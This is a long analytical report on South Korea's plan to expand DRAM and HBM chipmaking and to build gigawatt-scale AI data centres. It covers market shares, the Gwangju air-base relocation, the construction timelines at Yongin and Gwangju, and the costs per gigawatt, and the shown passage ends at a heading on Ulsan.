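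SK Hynix's lead in HBM held back its DRAM revenue growth for part of 2026. Makers and customers usually settle HBM prices well ahead, so these prices stayed the same while ordinary DRAM prices rose every month. SK Hynix's DRAM revenue grew 38 percent in the second quarter, compared with more than 60 percent for both Samsung and Micron. TrendForce attributed the slower growth to the large share of HBM in SK Hynix's shipments, according to Hartware's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*.

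HBM and ordinary DRAM now cost nearly the same per bit. TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. An ordinary 16-gigabit DDR5 chip had a contract price of $51 in November, or about $3.20 per gigabit. HBM takes up more wafer area per bit and needs expensive stacking, so at the lower end of that range a maker would earn more from ordinary DRAM. This matters for the southwestern fabs because Chinese competition is closest in ordinary DRAM.

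### CXMT and the Chinese challenge

Revenue at ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker, doubled from $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $14.6 billion in the second, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The table uses TrendForce's figures. Micron's 2025 share is calculated from its revenue, and CXMT's upper limit for the latest quarter is the share that remains after subtracting those of the other makers.

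| Share of DRAM revenue, percent | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 32.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 | 37.8 |
| SK Hynix | 33.2 | 28.8 | 24.9 | 28.7 |
| Micron | 25.7 | 22.4 | 23.3 | 20.6 |
| CXMT | – | 7.6 | 9.5 | under 10 |
| World revenue, $ billion | 41 | 97 | 155 | 193 |

CXMT used to sell mostly to phone makers. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* puts its server revenue above its mobile revenue for the first time. Server memory is also the source of the Korean companies' record profits, although CXMT's buyers are probably mostly Chinese.

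CXMT is much further behind in HBM. At the end of 2025 it was still preparing to mass-produce HBM3, which SK Hynix had been making since 2022 and which is two versions older than HBM4. American export controls also keep CXMT from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers. SK Hynix's lead of about four years is comfortable for a fab that opens in 2028, but the southwestern fabs are due in the mid-2030s, and CXMT's position by then is hard to predict.

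Park Jae-guen, a semiconductor expert at Hanyang University, described the plan as an effort to keep South Korea's technological edge over China and other competitors (quoted in Park (2026), *‘Race against time’*). More fabs protect market share and lower costs, but they do not by themselves produce better technology. The danger is that CXMT, which has state shareholders, keeps expanding through a downturn in which Samsung and SK Hynix would cut back. Prices would then take longer to recover than they did after 2023.

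### What the companies agreed in San Francisco

President Lee took the plan to potential customers at a summit in San Francisco on 24 July 2026, where he met the heads of Nvidia, Broadcom, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. The same day, his policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, announced a semiconductor partnership worth $950 billion. It comprises $750 billion of memory chips from SK Hynix to American companies and $200 billion of chips from Samsung to Broadcom, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's SK Hynix, Samsung Elec sign $1.2t partnership* (2026), whose title gives the total in Singapore dollars.

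The agreements behind these numbers are less firm than the word "deal" suggests. Samsung and Broadcom signed a memorandum of understanding that runs to 2030 and also covers contract manufacturing of Broadcom's chips, so only part of the $200 billion is for memory. SK Group signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for more than $500 billion, which Nam describes as covering memory supply and data centres. Some of that money would presumably go from SK to Nvidia, since SK Telecom is to receive Nvidia's processors. It is unclear how much of the letter's value Kim counted towards the $750 billion, and he gave no end date for SK's part, saying only that it was long-term.

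Documents of both kinds normally record an intention without obliging anyone to buy. The presidential office's *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026) says that the companies "agreed to pursue" the projects. SK Hynix signed an earlier letter of this kind with OpenAI in October 2025. At the time, SK Hynix noted that OpenAI was asking for more than twice the world's HBM capacity, according to *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (The Korea Times, 2025). No supplier could have delivered that much, so the letter at best stated how much OpenAI hoped to need.

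Even at face value, $950 billion is less than it sounds at current prices. SK Hynix sold about $79 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate it would reach $750 billion in under two and a half years. Samsung's $200 billion over five years is $40 billion a year, about a tenth of its chip division's current sales.

### The contracts that do bind

The better evidence of demand is the long-term supply agreements that both companies have been signing with customers. SK Hynix has 14, mostly for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Each sets a price band and requires a deposit or similar guarantee, so a customer who backs out loses something. Samsung has signed agreements with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten more. It wants such agreements to cover 60 to 70 percent of its capacity in 2030.

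SK Hynix went further on its October call, describing its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029. But that claim includes demand still under negotiation as well as signed orders. The company considers these negotiations very likely to succeed, and it may well be right, but buyers who have not yet paid a deposit can still withdraw.

TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* expects such agreements to make prices less volatile than in earlier cycles. So far they have been tested only in a shortage, when they held prices down for customers. They will be harder to maintain when the market price drops below the band and customers with full warehouses ask to renegotiate. A supplier that refuses may lose the next contract. How many customers would pay the agreed price instead of asking for a lower one depends on the size of the deposits.

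The agreements are good evidence that the plants at Pyeongtaek, Cheongju and Yongin will have customers in their first years. They provide no evidence about customers for the southwestern fabs in Gwangju, because a five-year agreement signed in 2026 ends around 2031, several years before those fabs are due to open.

### The case for doubling capacity

The government aims to double DRAM capacity in five years, which is growth of about 15 percent a year. SK Hynix expects the DRAM market, measured in bits, to grow by around 25 percent in 2027, and says it would grow faster if makers could supply more. If demand grew by 25 percent every year, it would triple in five years. If the government is measuring capacity in wafers, the number of bits per wafer would have to rise by about 9 percent a year for Korean output to keep up.

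Asked about oversupply on the October call, SK Hynix said that adding fabs does not increase supply proportionally, because each new generation of DRAM shrinks less than the one before and HBM uses more of a fab's resources per bit. Samsung makes a similar point about the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, whose chips are larger and need more layers of wiring. By this argument, much of the new capacity will go into making more complicated chips, and at least twice as many wafers will be needed.

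SK Hynix cites estimates that the large cloud companies will raise their capital spending by more than 60 percent in 2027, and that the market for AI data-centre infrastructure will grow about 40 percent a year until 2030. It also expects the memory shortage to last until 2030. Samsung, more cautiously, says research firms expect supply to remain tight in 2028.

### The case that the chips arrive too late

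SK Hynix's forecast gives reason to doubt that the southwestern fabs will find buyers. If the shortage lasts until 2030 and the fabs open in the mid-2030s, they will open about five years after it ends. They would then need a second shortage, or unbroken growth in demand that nobody has yet forecast in any detail. Such forecasts also change with the market. In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027 (Asia Economy's *SK Hynix* (2025)), and within a year it pushed the expected end of the shortage back by three years. The earlier forecast has so far turned out too cautious.

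The other problem is how much more customers can pay. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that cloud companies' capital spending will grow 50 percent in 2027, and that memory's share of that spending will rise from 47 to 68 percent. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 in 2026, $47 of it on memory. In 2027 it would spend $150, with $102 on memory and $48 on everything else. Its spending on memory would more than double, while its spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would fall by about 9 percent. A company has little use for twice the memory with fewer processors, so most of the increase in memory spending would have to come from higher prices.

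Some buyers have begun looking for ways to use less memory because of such prices. Chinese media have reported that Nvidia is moving part of its HBM from stacks of twelve chips to stacks of eight. SK Hynix replied that customers are trying to spread scarce memory over more processors and that its outlook for HBM demand has not changed. TrendForce also sees buyers switching to memory modules with less capacity. If companies learn to run AI models with less memory, some of that saving will remain after prices fall.

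Investors seem less sure of demand than the chipmakers are. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American flash-memory subsidiary, dropped its plans for a stock-market listing in October. SK Hynix's chief executive attributed the decision to volatile markets and a correction in semiconductor shares.

Lower prices would limit the damage from a glut by bringing back the PC and phone makers who are now cutting their orders, so a glut would hurt revenue more than volume. The companies could also survive a steep fall in prices. With costs at a fifth of sales, SK Hynix would break even if prices dropped 80 percent. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to earn about $1.7 trillion from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, which would pay for several bad years.

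However, a chipmaker could survive a fall in prices and still be unable to build everything on the list. If prices halved and SK Hynix sold the same volume at the same cost, its operating profit would be about 124 trillion won a year. It has pledged to spend 110 trillion won a year for ten years, which would leave little or nothing for shareholders after tax. Even at half of today's price, memory would cost more than twice what it did in 2025. SK Hynix can therefore meet its pledge only if memory stays far more expensive than it was before this boom, or if the volume it sells grows very quickly.

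A glut around 2029 or 2030 would probably delay the southwestern fabs more than it would endanger either company. SK Hynix, for example, can finish its Yongin fabs first.

### Signs to watch

The earliest warning usually comes from the spot market, where traders buy and sell chips for immediate delivery. When spot prices fall below contract prices and stay there, contract prices tend to follow within a few months. The contract price of a 128-gigabit NAND flash chip already fell 8 percent in November, from $30.60 to $28.20, while DRAM rose 2 percent. One month of falling flash prices is weak evidence, but a fall that spread to server DRAM would be serious.

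The cloud companies' spending plans for 2027 and 2028 will show whether the demand forecasts hold. Even before the new fabs opened, growth well below the 50 to 60 percent that TrendForce and SK Hynix expect for 2027 would weaken the case for more capacity. CXMT's sales outside China would be another bad sign, particularly if a large American or European cloud company approved its server memory.

A fall in prices would test whether customers with long-term agreements keep taking deliveries at the bottom of the price band. If most do, the companies will have grounds for saying that this cycle is different, and banks and boards will find it easier to back the next round of fabs. For the southwest, the sign of demand to look for is a customer paying a deposit on chips for delivery after 2033.

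## Building the chip plants

The government wants the first chips from Gwangju in June 2030, four years after the announcement. SK Hynix's site at Yongin is taking twice as long. The company chose the site in early 2019 and began building its first fab there in February 2025. The first clean room is due in the first half of 2027. Permits, land and site works took about six of those eight years.

### From land to the first chips

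Before a new fab is built, the government designates an industrial complex and approves a plan for its plots, roads and utilities, and a developer buys the land. The developer for Samsung's Yongin site and for Gwangju is Korea Land & Housing Corporation (LH), a state-owned company. LH also levels the land and lays roads, drains and pipes.

The chipmaker then builds the shell, which must be very stiff because the machines that print circuits cannot tolerate vibration. Contractors fit out the clean room inside it in sections, so technicians can install machines in the first section while building continues in the others. The chipmaker must order some machines more than a year ahead, particularly the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

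During trial production, engineers try to raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. This is slow because a wafer takes around three months to go through all the steps, and engineers can't see the full effect of a correction until the wafer is finished. Customers also test samples before they order in quantity. During ramp-up, the company adds machines and clean rooms until the fab is full.

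The usual durations in the table are rough, and the stages overlap. The dates for Samsung's Yongin site come from *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks* (Ko, 2026).

| Stage | Usual duration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Site choice, approval, land purchase | 3 to 5 years | Samsung, Yongin: March 2023 to October 2026 |
| Ground works | 1 to 2 years | Samsung, Yongin: October 2026 to 2028 |
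| Shell and first clean room | About 2 years | SK Hynix, second Yongin fab: July 2027 to June 2029 |
| First machines and trial production | 6 to 12 months | Samsung, first Pyeongtaek fab: finished within 26 months of ground-breaking |
| Ramp-up | 1 to 4 years | SK Hynix, first Yongin fab: further clean rooms until the end of 2030 |

Pyeongtaek is the encouraging example for Gwangju. Samsung broke ground on its first fab there in May 2015, on land that was ready for building, and began mass production in July 2017. A company with enough money can therefore start mass production a little over two years after breaking ground, but in Gwangju the government has to provide land that is ready for building.

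### An air base as a building site

The day before the June briefing, Financial News' *Samsung to build front-end production in Gwangju and back-end production in Asan* (2026) reported that Samsung had settled on Cheomdan 3 District, an industrial area in Gwangju. Samsung had also looked at Muan and Haenam on the coast but found the air there too salty and humid for chipmaking. SK Hynix was still weighing Jangseong, north of Gwangju, against sites abroad.

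On 6 July the president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced that both companies would build on Gwangju's military air base, which they had called the most suitable of the candidate sites. The base offers about 8.26 square kilometres for four fabs, slightly more land than Samsung has for six at Yongin. The ground is already level. The state also owns most of a military airfield, so LH should avoid much of the bargaining over land that it has had at Yongin.

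The air force has to leave the Gwangju Airport site before the plants can be built there. The government wants to move the military base and the civilian airport beside it to Muan, according to Lee (2026), in *Gwangju Airport site chosen for southwestern chip hub*. The military move had been stuck for more than a decade because no neighbouring municipality would take the base. Nam (2026) reports in *Tight timeline puts southwestern chip cluster plan at risk* that Muan became the preliminary candidate in April 2026, but its governor, Kim San, insisted that the civilian airport move first and that the county receive more than 1 trillion won in support. After the June announcement, Muan promised full cooperation.

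In July a committee of central and regional officials was preparing to designate Muan as a candidate site, according to The Korea Times' *Relocation of Gwangju military airport speeds up for chip cluster* (2026). The move also requires a local referendum, which Nam expected around October. In mid-November, the technology newspaper ETNews still called the relocation the biggest uncertainty in the southwestern project.

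Even if Muan votes in favour, its new base will not be finished until the end of 2032, two and a half years after the first chips are due. The government therefore plans to vacate the Gwangju base before the Muan base is ready. *광주 군공항 이전·반도체 산단 병행 추진…2029년 팹 1차 완공* (장, 2026) reports that on 10 August the president told the defence ministry to move the Gwangju base's functions temporarily to other airfields by mid-2028. The airfields under consideration include Yecheon, Seosan and Chungju. Gwangju's units would then operate from temporary bases for more than four years.

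Defence researchers criticised this at a National Assembly forum on 15 September. Lim Cheol-gyun argued that the government should establish how much of Gwangju's fighting capability other bases could reproduce, and only then set the date. Kim Jae-beom of Yonsei University asked who would take responsibility for national security if the compressed schedule went wrong. Both objected to a factory schedule determining when an air base closes, though neither opposed building the fabs.

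The United States also has a say because its air force shares the Gwangju base. The presidential office said in July that it had begun talks with Washington. Yoon Young-dae, who advises the city of Daegu on moving its own military facilities, told the forum that areas for American or joint use cover about 520,000 pyeong, or 1.7 square kilometres. That is roughly a fifth of the site. After the American military formally returns this land, the soil must be tested and any contamination removed. Yoon said the clean-up took at least four to five years at former American bases in Uijeongbu and Dongducheon. If the American military returned the Gwangju land in mid-2028 and it needed similar work, construction there could not start before 2032 or 2033.

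### The ammunition depot first

The government wants to start at the edge of the base, on about 2.08 square kilometres that include land set aside for an ammunition depot, which it can free sooner than the runways. This should be enough for two fabs, at about one square kilometre each. Samsung's Yongin complex allows 1.3 square kilometres per fab, but that site also has to hold power plants and housing. Much depends on whether the American areas overlap with the land to be developed first. Level ground may also be less of an advantage here, because the flat part of an airfield is its runways.

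According to material the city published in September, SK Hynix wants as much land at the site as it can get and had met city officials nine times since July. Samsung cares more about speed. Kim Yong-kwan, head of strategy at its chip division, said in August that preparations for the southwest would start much earlier than planned.

Kim Jung-kwan, the industry minister, discussed the project in the National Assembly's budget committee on 10 November. The government is aiming for initial power and water supplies by the end of 2028, two finished fabs by the end of 2029 and the first mass production in June 2030. SK Hynix allows 22 or 23 months from the start of construction to the first clean room at its two newest projects, in Yongin and Cheongju. On that schedule, work on the Gwangju fabs has to begin by about February 2028. At Samsung's Pyeongtaek pace of 26 months from the start of construction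 to the first output, it could begin as late as April. The aircraft are due to leave after both dates, so the first two fabs can meet the target only if they are built on the depot land.

The permits do not fit this schedule well. *LH, 호남권 반도체산단 설계 착수⋯내년 중순 승인 목표* (나, 2026) reports that LH began designing the complex on 1 October, after choosing a contractor in 58 days instead of the usual 107. LH plans to apply for approval by the end of 2026 and expects to receive it in mid-2027. At the November hearing, however, the vice land minister, Kim Yi-tak, spoke of designating the complex in the second half of 2027. According to iNews24, the city and the government hope to start ground works in early 2027, months before either date.

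Starting early would require some kind of advance permission. Kim Jung-kwan told the committee that the government was considering building on parts of the site before the air base moves, but that would solve only the problem of access. If LH waited for approval until, say, October 2027 and then needed 15 months for ground works, the shortest time its Yongin schedule implies, the companies could begin building in January 2029. At the Pyeongtaek pace, the first chips would come out in March 2031, which would still be very fast but nine months late.

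In July the city hoped to start construction as early as the end of 2026, but by October it was aiming for early 2027. The target for the first chips is still 2030. President Lee's single five-year term ends in June of that year, which may help explain why the target hasn't moved. Industry officials told Nam that the government should be more flexible instead of sticking to a political timetable.

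The vice industry minister, Moon Shin-hak, gave another estimate that is hard to reconcile with the target. He said in July that securing land alone for Samsung's Yongin complex took seven to nine years and that the government wanted to cut preparation in the southwest to two or three. Counting from July 2026, preparation would end between mid-2028 and mid-2029. That would leave at most a year and a half to build two fabs by the end of 2029, unless the companies start building before preparation is finished.

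Moon's comparison also makes Yongin look slower than it was. LH started work there three years and seven months after the site was chosen. Seven to nine years better fits the time from site selection to the opening of the first fab under the original plan. The time saving he promised for Gwangju is therefore probably smaller than it sounds, which makes it slightly more believable.

### Why the dates disagree

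Press reports give at least four dates for the southwestern fabs, partly because they refer to different events. The 2029 date is for the first stage of construction. Money Today's *Minister of Trade, Industry and Energy* gives it for completing the industrial complex's first phase, while 장's headline applies it to the first fabs. The November schedule includes both, with two fabs complete at the end of 2029. Those fabs are supposed to start mass production in June 2030.

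Chiang (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix race to make Gwangju memory hub operational*, describes a target of four fabs operating within four years. This seems to combine the project's total number of fabs with the date for its first output. The government expects only two fabs to be running in mid-2030, four years after the announcement, and has given no date for the other two.

Asia Media Centre says the project will be completed in the mid-2030s, which is the most plausible date for all four fabs. A fab can be called "complete" long before all its clean rooms are installed. SK Hynix will be adding clean rooms to its first Yongin fab up to the end of 2030, almost six years after construction began. A Gwangju fab that started in spring 2028 and grew at the same pace would have all its clean rooms in early 2034. The second pair would come later, since the present base occupies at least some of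 their land.

On the government's schedule, the first pair of plants could still deliver some chips under the supply contracts signed in 2026, but the second pair would come too late.

### What the companies have signed

At a ceremony in Gwangju on 30 June, Samsung, SK and the packaging company Amkor signed a memorandum with five ministries covering the 896 trillion won investment in the southwest (안, 2026, *삼성·SK, 서남권 896조원 투자…정부·기업 MOU 체결*). Samsung and SK Hynix made a more specific promise in the power agreement of 12 August, agreeing to share the cost of supply lines to the site and to use the electricity.

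The city expected SK Hynix to sign a site agreement in October, but the month ended without one. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, inspected the base on October 9 and promised to build as fast as possible, according to the city. Kim Jung-kwan said in November that the companies first had to settle the fab layout, which also determines where substations and wastewater plants go. He expected them to finish by the end of that month.

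On 30 November both companies were still expected to sign agreements in the coming weeks, according to Nam (2026), in *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure*. The agreements will probably set out how much land each company gets and what infrastructure the state provides, but they will not be binding. Nam also reports that the US Trade Representative has cited the Gwangju complex as an example of Korean industrial policy that adds to excess chip capacity, which raises the possibility of tariffs.

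A delay of a month or two in a non-binding agreement does little harm by itself, and a careful layout may save time later. The lack of a layout matters more, because LH needs one to finish the plan it has promised to submit by the end of the year. Kim told the committee that no company had shown any intention of withdrawing, which is credible because the companies have committed very little so far. A chip industry source quoted by iNews24 in September said the companies could decide when and how much to invest only once the plans for power and water were more definite.

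### Yongin on a shorter timetable

Yongin is much further along. SK Hynix is finishing the first of its four fabs there, and the site began receiving power in July. Samsung plans to build its six fabs on a separate site of 7.78 square kilometres, where LH planned to start work in October 2026. A consortium led by Daewoo E&C won the groundworks and infrastructure contract with a bid of 868.6 billion won. The first zone covers 3.45 square kilometres and includes the plot for Samsung's first fab.

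Officials have given different versions of how far the plan brings forward each company's last fab:

| Who gave the dates | SK Hynix's last Yongin fab | Samsung's last Yongin fab |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Yong-beom, 24 June | 2044 to 2034 | 2048 to 2034 or 2035 |
| Ministries, 29 June | 12 years earlier | 7 years earlier |
| Kim Jung-kwan, 11 August | 2045 to 2033 | 2047 to 2039 |
| LH, October | – | 2047 to 2040 |

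The August dates match the 12 years exactly for SK Hynix but give Samsung eight years instead of seven. LH's date gives Samsung seven. Kim Yong-beom's much earlier dates for Samsung may have reflected what the company needed rather than what LH thought it could deliver.

Most of the time saved so far came from faster procedures. The government approved the plan for Samsung's Yongin complex one year and nine months after choosing the site, compared with an average of four and a half years for national complexes. Compensation began one year and seven months earlier than usual. LH wants approval for the Gwangju complex about a year after the site is chosen, which would be faster than at Yongin.

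Samsung now hopes to open its first Yongin fab in 2029, one to two years earlier than planned, according to *Samsung targets 2029 Yongin fab opening as infrastructure timetable tightens* (Wang, 2026). That leaves almost no slack, because LH aims to have the plot ready for construction by 2028. If construction takes 26 months, as it did at Pyeongtaek, it would have to start by October 2027 for the fab to produce anything in 2029. Kim Yong-kwan of Samsung said in August that he thought progress at the complex was "still slow" and asked for more support.

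The dispute over compensation could slow it further. The Korea Federation for Environmental Movement, an activist group, says more than half of the landowners have refused LH's offers. LH disputes this, saying compensation is complete or at the settlement stage for 99 percent of the private land. But LH also says that only 43 percent of the owners have accepted its terms, and that the rest have asked for an expropriation ruling in the hope of more money. The 99 percent therefore measures progress through the procedure rather than owners' agreement, and LH's figures are consistent with the activists' claim.

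Refusals will not necessarily stop the project. Under Korean law, a land tribunal can set the price, and the developer can take ownership once it has paid or deposited the money. Moving people, livestock and businesses off the site is the larger risk to the schedule. LH has found a place nearby for them but was still discussing the move in October. Surveys for buried cultural heritage were under way at 27 places on the site, and residents object to new transmission towers.

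Yongin's progress affects the southwest because Samsung and SK Hynix need many of the same contractors, engineers and machines for both sites. Samsung is also building its fifth line at Pyeongtaek, and SK Hynix told investors in July that its current expansion would centre on the M15X plant at Cheongju and the first Yongin fab (권, 2026, *'60조 실적' 발표 직후 광주로…SK하이닉스 사장단, 새 팹 부지 점검*). If a project has to wait, it will probably be Gwangju, where neither company has a fab under construction.

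If disputes delayed Samsung's later fabs at Yongin, Gwangju's empty, state-owned site would also become more attractive. But industry officials told Nam that both companies had originally preferred to expand at Yongin, where their suppliers are close and staff can move more easily. It would take a long delay there to change their minds.

### Packaging in Chungcheong, suppliers in the southeast

The 81 trillion won HBM packaging project in Chungcheong is the part of the chip plan most likely to be finished on time. Samsung and SK Hynix are both building at existing sites, so neither has to wait for an air force base to relocate. A packaging plant also needs much less water than a fab and fewer of the most expensive machines.

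On 12 November President Lee and Samsung's chairman attended a ceremony at the Onyang campus in Asan to start work on three Samsung projects in Chungcheong. ETNews contrasted Chungcheong, where construction has begun, with the southwest, where the search for land continues. In August the government had hoped that six companies, including some outside the chip industry, would break ground in Chungcheong during 2026, so that target measures progress on the regional programme more than progress on HBM.

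These packaging plants can stack DRAM from Pyeongtaek, Cheongju and Yongin, so they do not depend on Gwangju for chips. If the southwestern fabs came five years late, the packaging lines would still have work, provided demand for HBM lasted. A Gwangju fab that made DRAM for HBM would depend more on them, because it would need somewhere to stack its chips and most of that capacity is currently planned for Chungcheong.

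The southeast has the least definite role, which is to supply the fabs with materials, parts and equipment. Gumi already has companies in this business. Twelve companies have announced investments in the region, and the government wanted eight of them to break ground in 2026 and finish in stages by 2028. But many of these projects are in other industries, so their progress will be a poor measure of chip supplies.

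Suppliers need orders from Samsung and SK Hynix more than they need an official title for their region. The government plans a 5 trillion won fund for chip suppliers and smaller firms, with contributions from the large companies. It also promises them access to a test fab where they can prove their products. This could help because chipmakers are reluctant to try an unproven chemical on a production line where a mistake can ruin thousands of wafers. But the fund is open to suppliers anywhere in the country, and many are already close to the fabs around Seoul.

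### Where a delay would show first

The earliest test is LH's application for approval of the Gwangju complex, due by the end of 2026. The application requires a layout, so a late one would mean that Samsung, SK Hynix and the government had not agreed on who builds where. The site agreements should come at about the same time. Their value will depend mainly on whether they assign plots within the first 2.08 square kilometres and give handover dates.

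The next step is ground works in early 2027. A construction contract for the depot land, like the one LH awarded at Yongin, and a permit to start work before the full plan is approved would be better evidence of progress than a groundbreaking ceremony, which officials can hold on any land they control. If neither the contract nor the permit exists by mid-2027, the June 2030 date will be very hard to meet.

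Before the air base site is available, Muan has to agree to take the base, the air force has to make room at other airfields, and Washington has to agree to return the American areas. The soil test results will matter almost as much as the date of the return. Problems at this stage would delay the second pair of fabs, but not necessarily the first.

The most telling date is early 2028, because Samsung or SK Hynix has to be building a fab in Gwangju by about April of that year. Its board would therefore have to approve the money in 2027 or very early in 2028. SK Hynix's board approved its second Yongin fab eleven months before the planned start of construction. With the same lead time, the board would need to decide on Gwangju between March and May 2027, probably before the government has approved the complex.

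## Building 18.4 gigawatts of data centres

Data centres should be quicker to build than the Gwangju fabs because they don't have to wait for an air base to move, and their servers can earn money without months of trial production. On 28 November 2026 GS broke ground on a data centre at Donghae, on the east coast. It was the first of the plan's gigawatt-class data centres to start construction, according to *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 시동… GS, 1.2GW 동해센터 첫삽* (박, 2026). The planned capacity is 1.2 gigawatts, but only 100 megawatts has building and power permits.

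### Two phases and six regions

SK has promised 5 of the first phase's 8.4 gigawatts, GS 2.4 and Naver 1. In the second phase, SK alone would add 10 gigawatts by 2035, tripling its capacity to 15. Han (2026) lists the regions in *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'*. The last column of the table adds the progress the companies had made.

| Company | Region | Planned GW | State by early December 2026 |
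|---|---|---|---|
| SK | Ulsan | 1 | 100 MW under construction; talks on 900 MW more |
| SK | Southwest (Honam) | 1 | In development with OpenAI |
| SK | Central region | 1 | Planned |
| SK | Daegu and North Gyeongsang | 2 | Planned |
| GS | Donghae, Gangwon province | 2.4 | Work started on 100 MW |
| Naver | Sejong and elsewhere in the central region | 1 | Work on new server rooms at an existing site |
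| SK (second phase) | Not fixed | 10 | Depends on demand |

SK's sites are the least settled. 비즈한국's *Attracting Big Tech AI Data Centers That ‘Devour Water and Electricity’* draws on the government's press release and names only Ulsan for SK in the first phase. The sites it lists total 4.4 gigawatts, a little over half of the 8.4. A Samil PwC map shows another 2 gigawatts for SK in Gangwon, probably in the second phase, which would bring the company to 7 gigawatts. Chey Tae-won said in June that SK would begin where it already had power and land. But SK Telecom has since set up a subsidiary, SK Hyper, to acquire sites and build substations, among other tasks, so SK probably did not have all the power and land it needed.

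### Does 2029 mean open or finished?

Most of the 8.4-gigawatt first phase is due to begin opening in 2029, but the phase will not be complete that year even if everything goes to plan. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon promised all 8.4 gigawatts "by 2029", according to Herald Business, but the companies' schedules run later. SK Telecom plans to open its 5 gigawatts "in stages starting in 2029", and Samil PwC describes the whole first phase in the same way. Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026) reports that GS expects to finish 1.2 gigawatts at Donghae in 2029 and the other 1.2 in 2030.

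Only 1.5 gigawatts of the 8.4-gigawatt first phase, or 18 percent, has a firm date, and all of it is due by the end of 2029. GS accounts for 1.2 gigawatts, and another 100 megawatts is under construction at Ulsan. Tech Times' *Naver, Nvidia Seal 1GW AI Factory Plan* (2026) reports that Naver wants the remaining 200 megawatts at Sejong by 2028. SK could add to this total, but it has given no completion date for the other 4.9 gigawatts of its share.

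### Several times what Korea has now

비즈한국 puts the capacity of all data centres in South Korea at barely 2 gigawatts, and Samil PwC puts it at 2.57. The first phase would add three to four times the country's current capacity, and both phases together would add seven to nine times. The largest existing facility, Naver's Gak Sejong, has a capacity of 47 megawatts. SK's Ulsan project with Amazon Web Services will be about twice that size when it reaches 100 megawatts.

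GS's planned Donghae site, on the Korean coast, would have two and a half times the capacity of the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. That was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

The comparison is rough. IT power covers only the computing equipment, not cooling, and Voltgrid News notes that GS's data-centre subsidiary has not said whether its figures mean IT power or power drawn from the grid. If they mean grid power, Donghae's computing capacity might be a fifth lower than the headline number.

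### What a gigawatt costs

The first phase's 550 trillion won for 8.4 gigawatts works out to about 65 trillion won per gigawatt, or $42 billion at the June exchange rate. SK Telecom estimates slightly more, about 70 trillion won, partly because memory prices are rising. Its regional plan uses the same rate. *정재헌 SKT 대표 "영남권에 2GW 이상 AIDC 구축…140조원 투자* (서, 2026) reports about 140 trillion won, including foreign capital, for more than 2 gigawatts in the southeast.

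At 65 trillion won per gigawatt, 18.4 gigawatts would cost about 1,200 trillion. This is consistent with the government's figure of "more than 1,000 trillion" and is a better estimate. A total of only 1,000 trillion would leave 450 trillion for the second phase, or 45 trillion per gigawatt, nearly a third less than in the first. SK does not seem to expect such a saving, since it has budgeted 1,000 trillion won for its own 15 gigawatts. GS would add as much as 120 trillion, and neither figure includes Naver's gigawatt.

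GS's buildings at Donghae, with their power and cooling equipment, would cost 30 trillion won, according to 장 (2026) in *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점*. Processors, memory and other equipment could bring the total to 120 trillion won, so three quarters of the money would go on this equipment, much of it imported. The total works out at 50 trillion won per gigawatt, well below the average for the first phase. At the average rate, Donghae would cost 157 trillion won.

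The plan's cost per gigawatt looks low compared with an estimate from Nvidia, the industry's main supplier. In August 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. Huang has a commercial interest in selling processors, but he gave that estimate before most of the rise in memory prices. The won has since strengthened, which narrows the gap. At the late November exchange rate, the plan's 65 trillion won per gigawatt is about $49 billion. A stronger won helps the Korean builders because they pay for American processors in dollars.

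None of these totals appears to include replacement equipment. Owners of AI processors commonly write them off over about five years, so a hall that opens in 2029 would need new ones around 2034, before SK has finished the second phase. If equipment makes up three quarters of the 550 trillion won, it would lose about 80 trillion won in value a year. That is more than four times SK Telecom's 2024 sales, and customers would have to cover that loss as well as the electricity.

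### From a field to a running server

A developer first looks for land near a substation with spare capacity and applies for a power system impact assessment, in which the authorities check whether the grid can carry the load. It then builds its own substation, the halls, backup power and cooling. Technicians install the racks, which are cabinets full of processors, one hall at a time, so finished halls can open and earn money while the rest of the site is still under construction.

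GS completed the early steps quickly. It signed an agreement with Gangwon province and the city of Donghae in July, received the grid assessment within three months, and got the building permit in October. After hearing from residents, it rerouted the underground power line around the town's traditional market. The next steps look harder, since GS plans to finish 100 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028 and another 1,100 by the end of 2029.

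Such a pace is possible. Colossus 2 grew from an empty warehouse in early 2025 to 946 megawatts in about a year and a half, partly because its owner ran gas turbines near the site instead of waiting for grid power. GS has not yet named a source of power for Donghae.

Naver's cloud company is also redesigning its server rooms at Sejong for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, because each rack draws so much power. *GPU 1008장 45평에”…네이버클라우드, '베라 루빈'에 맞춰 서버실 다시 짠다* (강, 2026) describes 1,008 processors in 45 pyeong, or about 150 square metres. At roughly 3 kilowatts per processor, cooling included, such a room would use 3 megawatts, and about 330 of them would use a gigawatt. Air can't carry away that much heat, so from 2027 Naver will equip new rooms with direct liquid cooling, in which coolant flows through plates on the chips.

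### Ulsan, the first test

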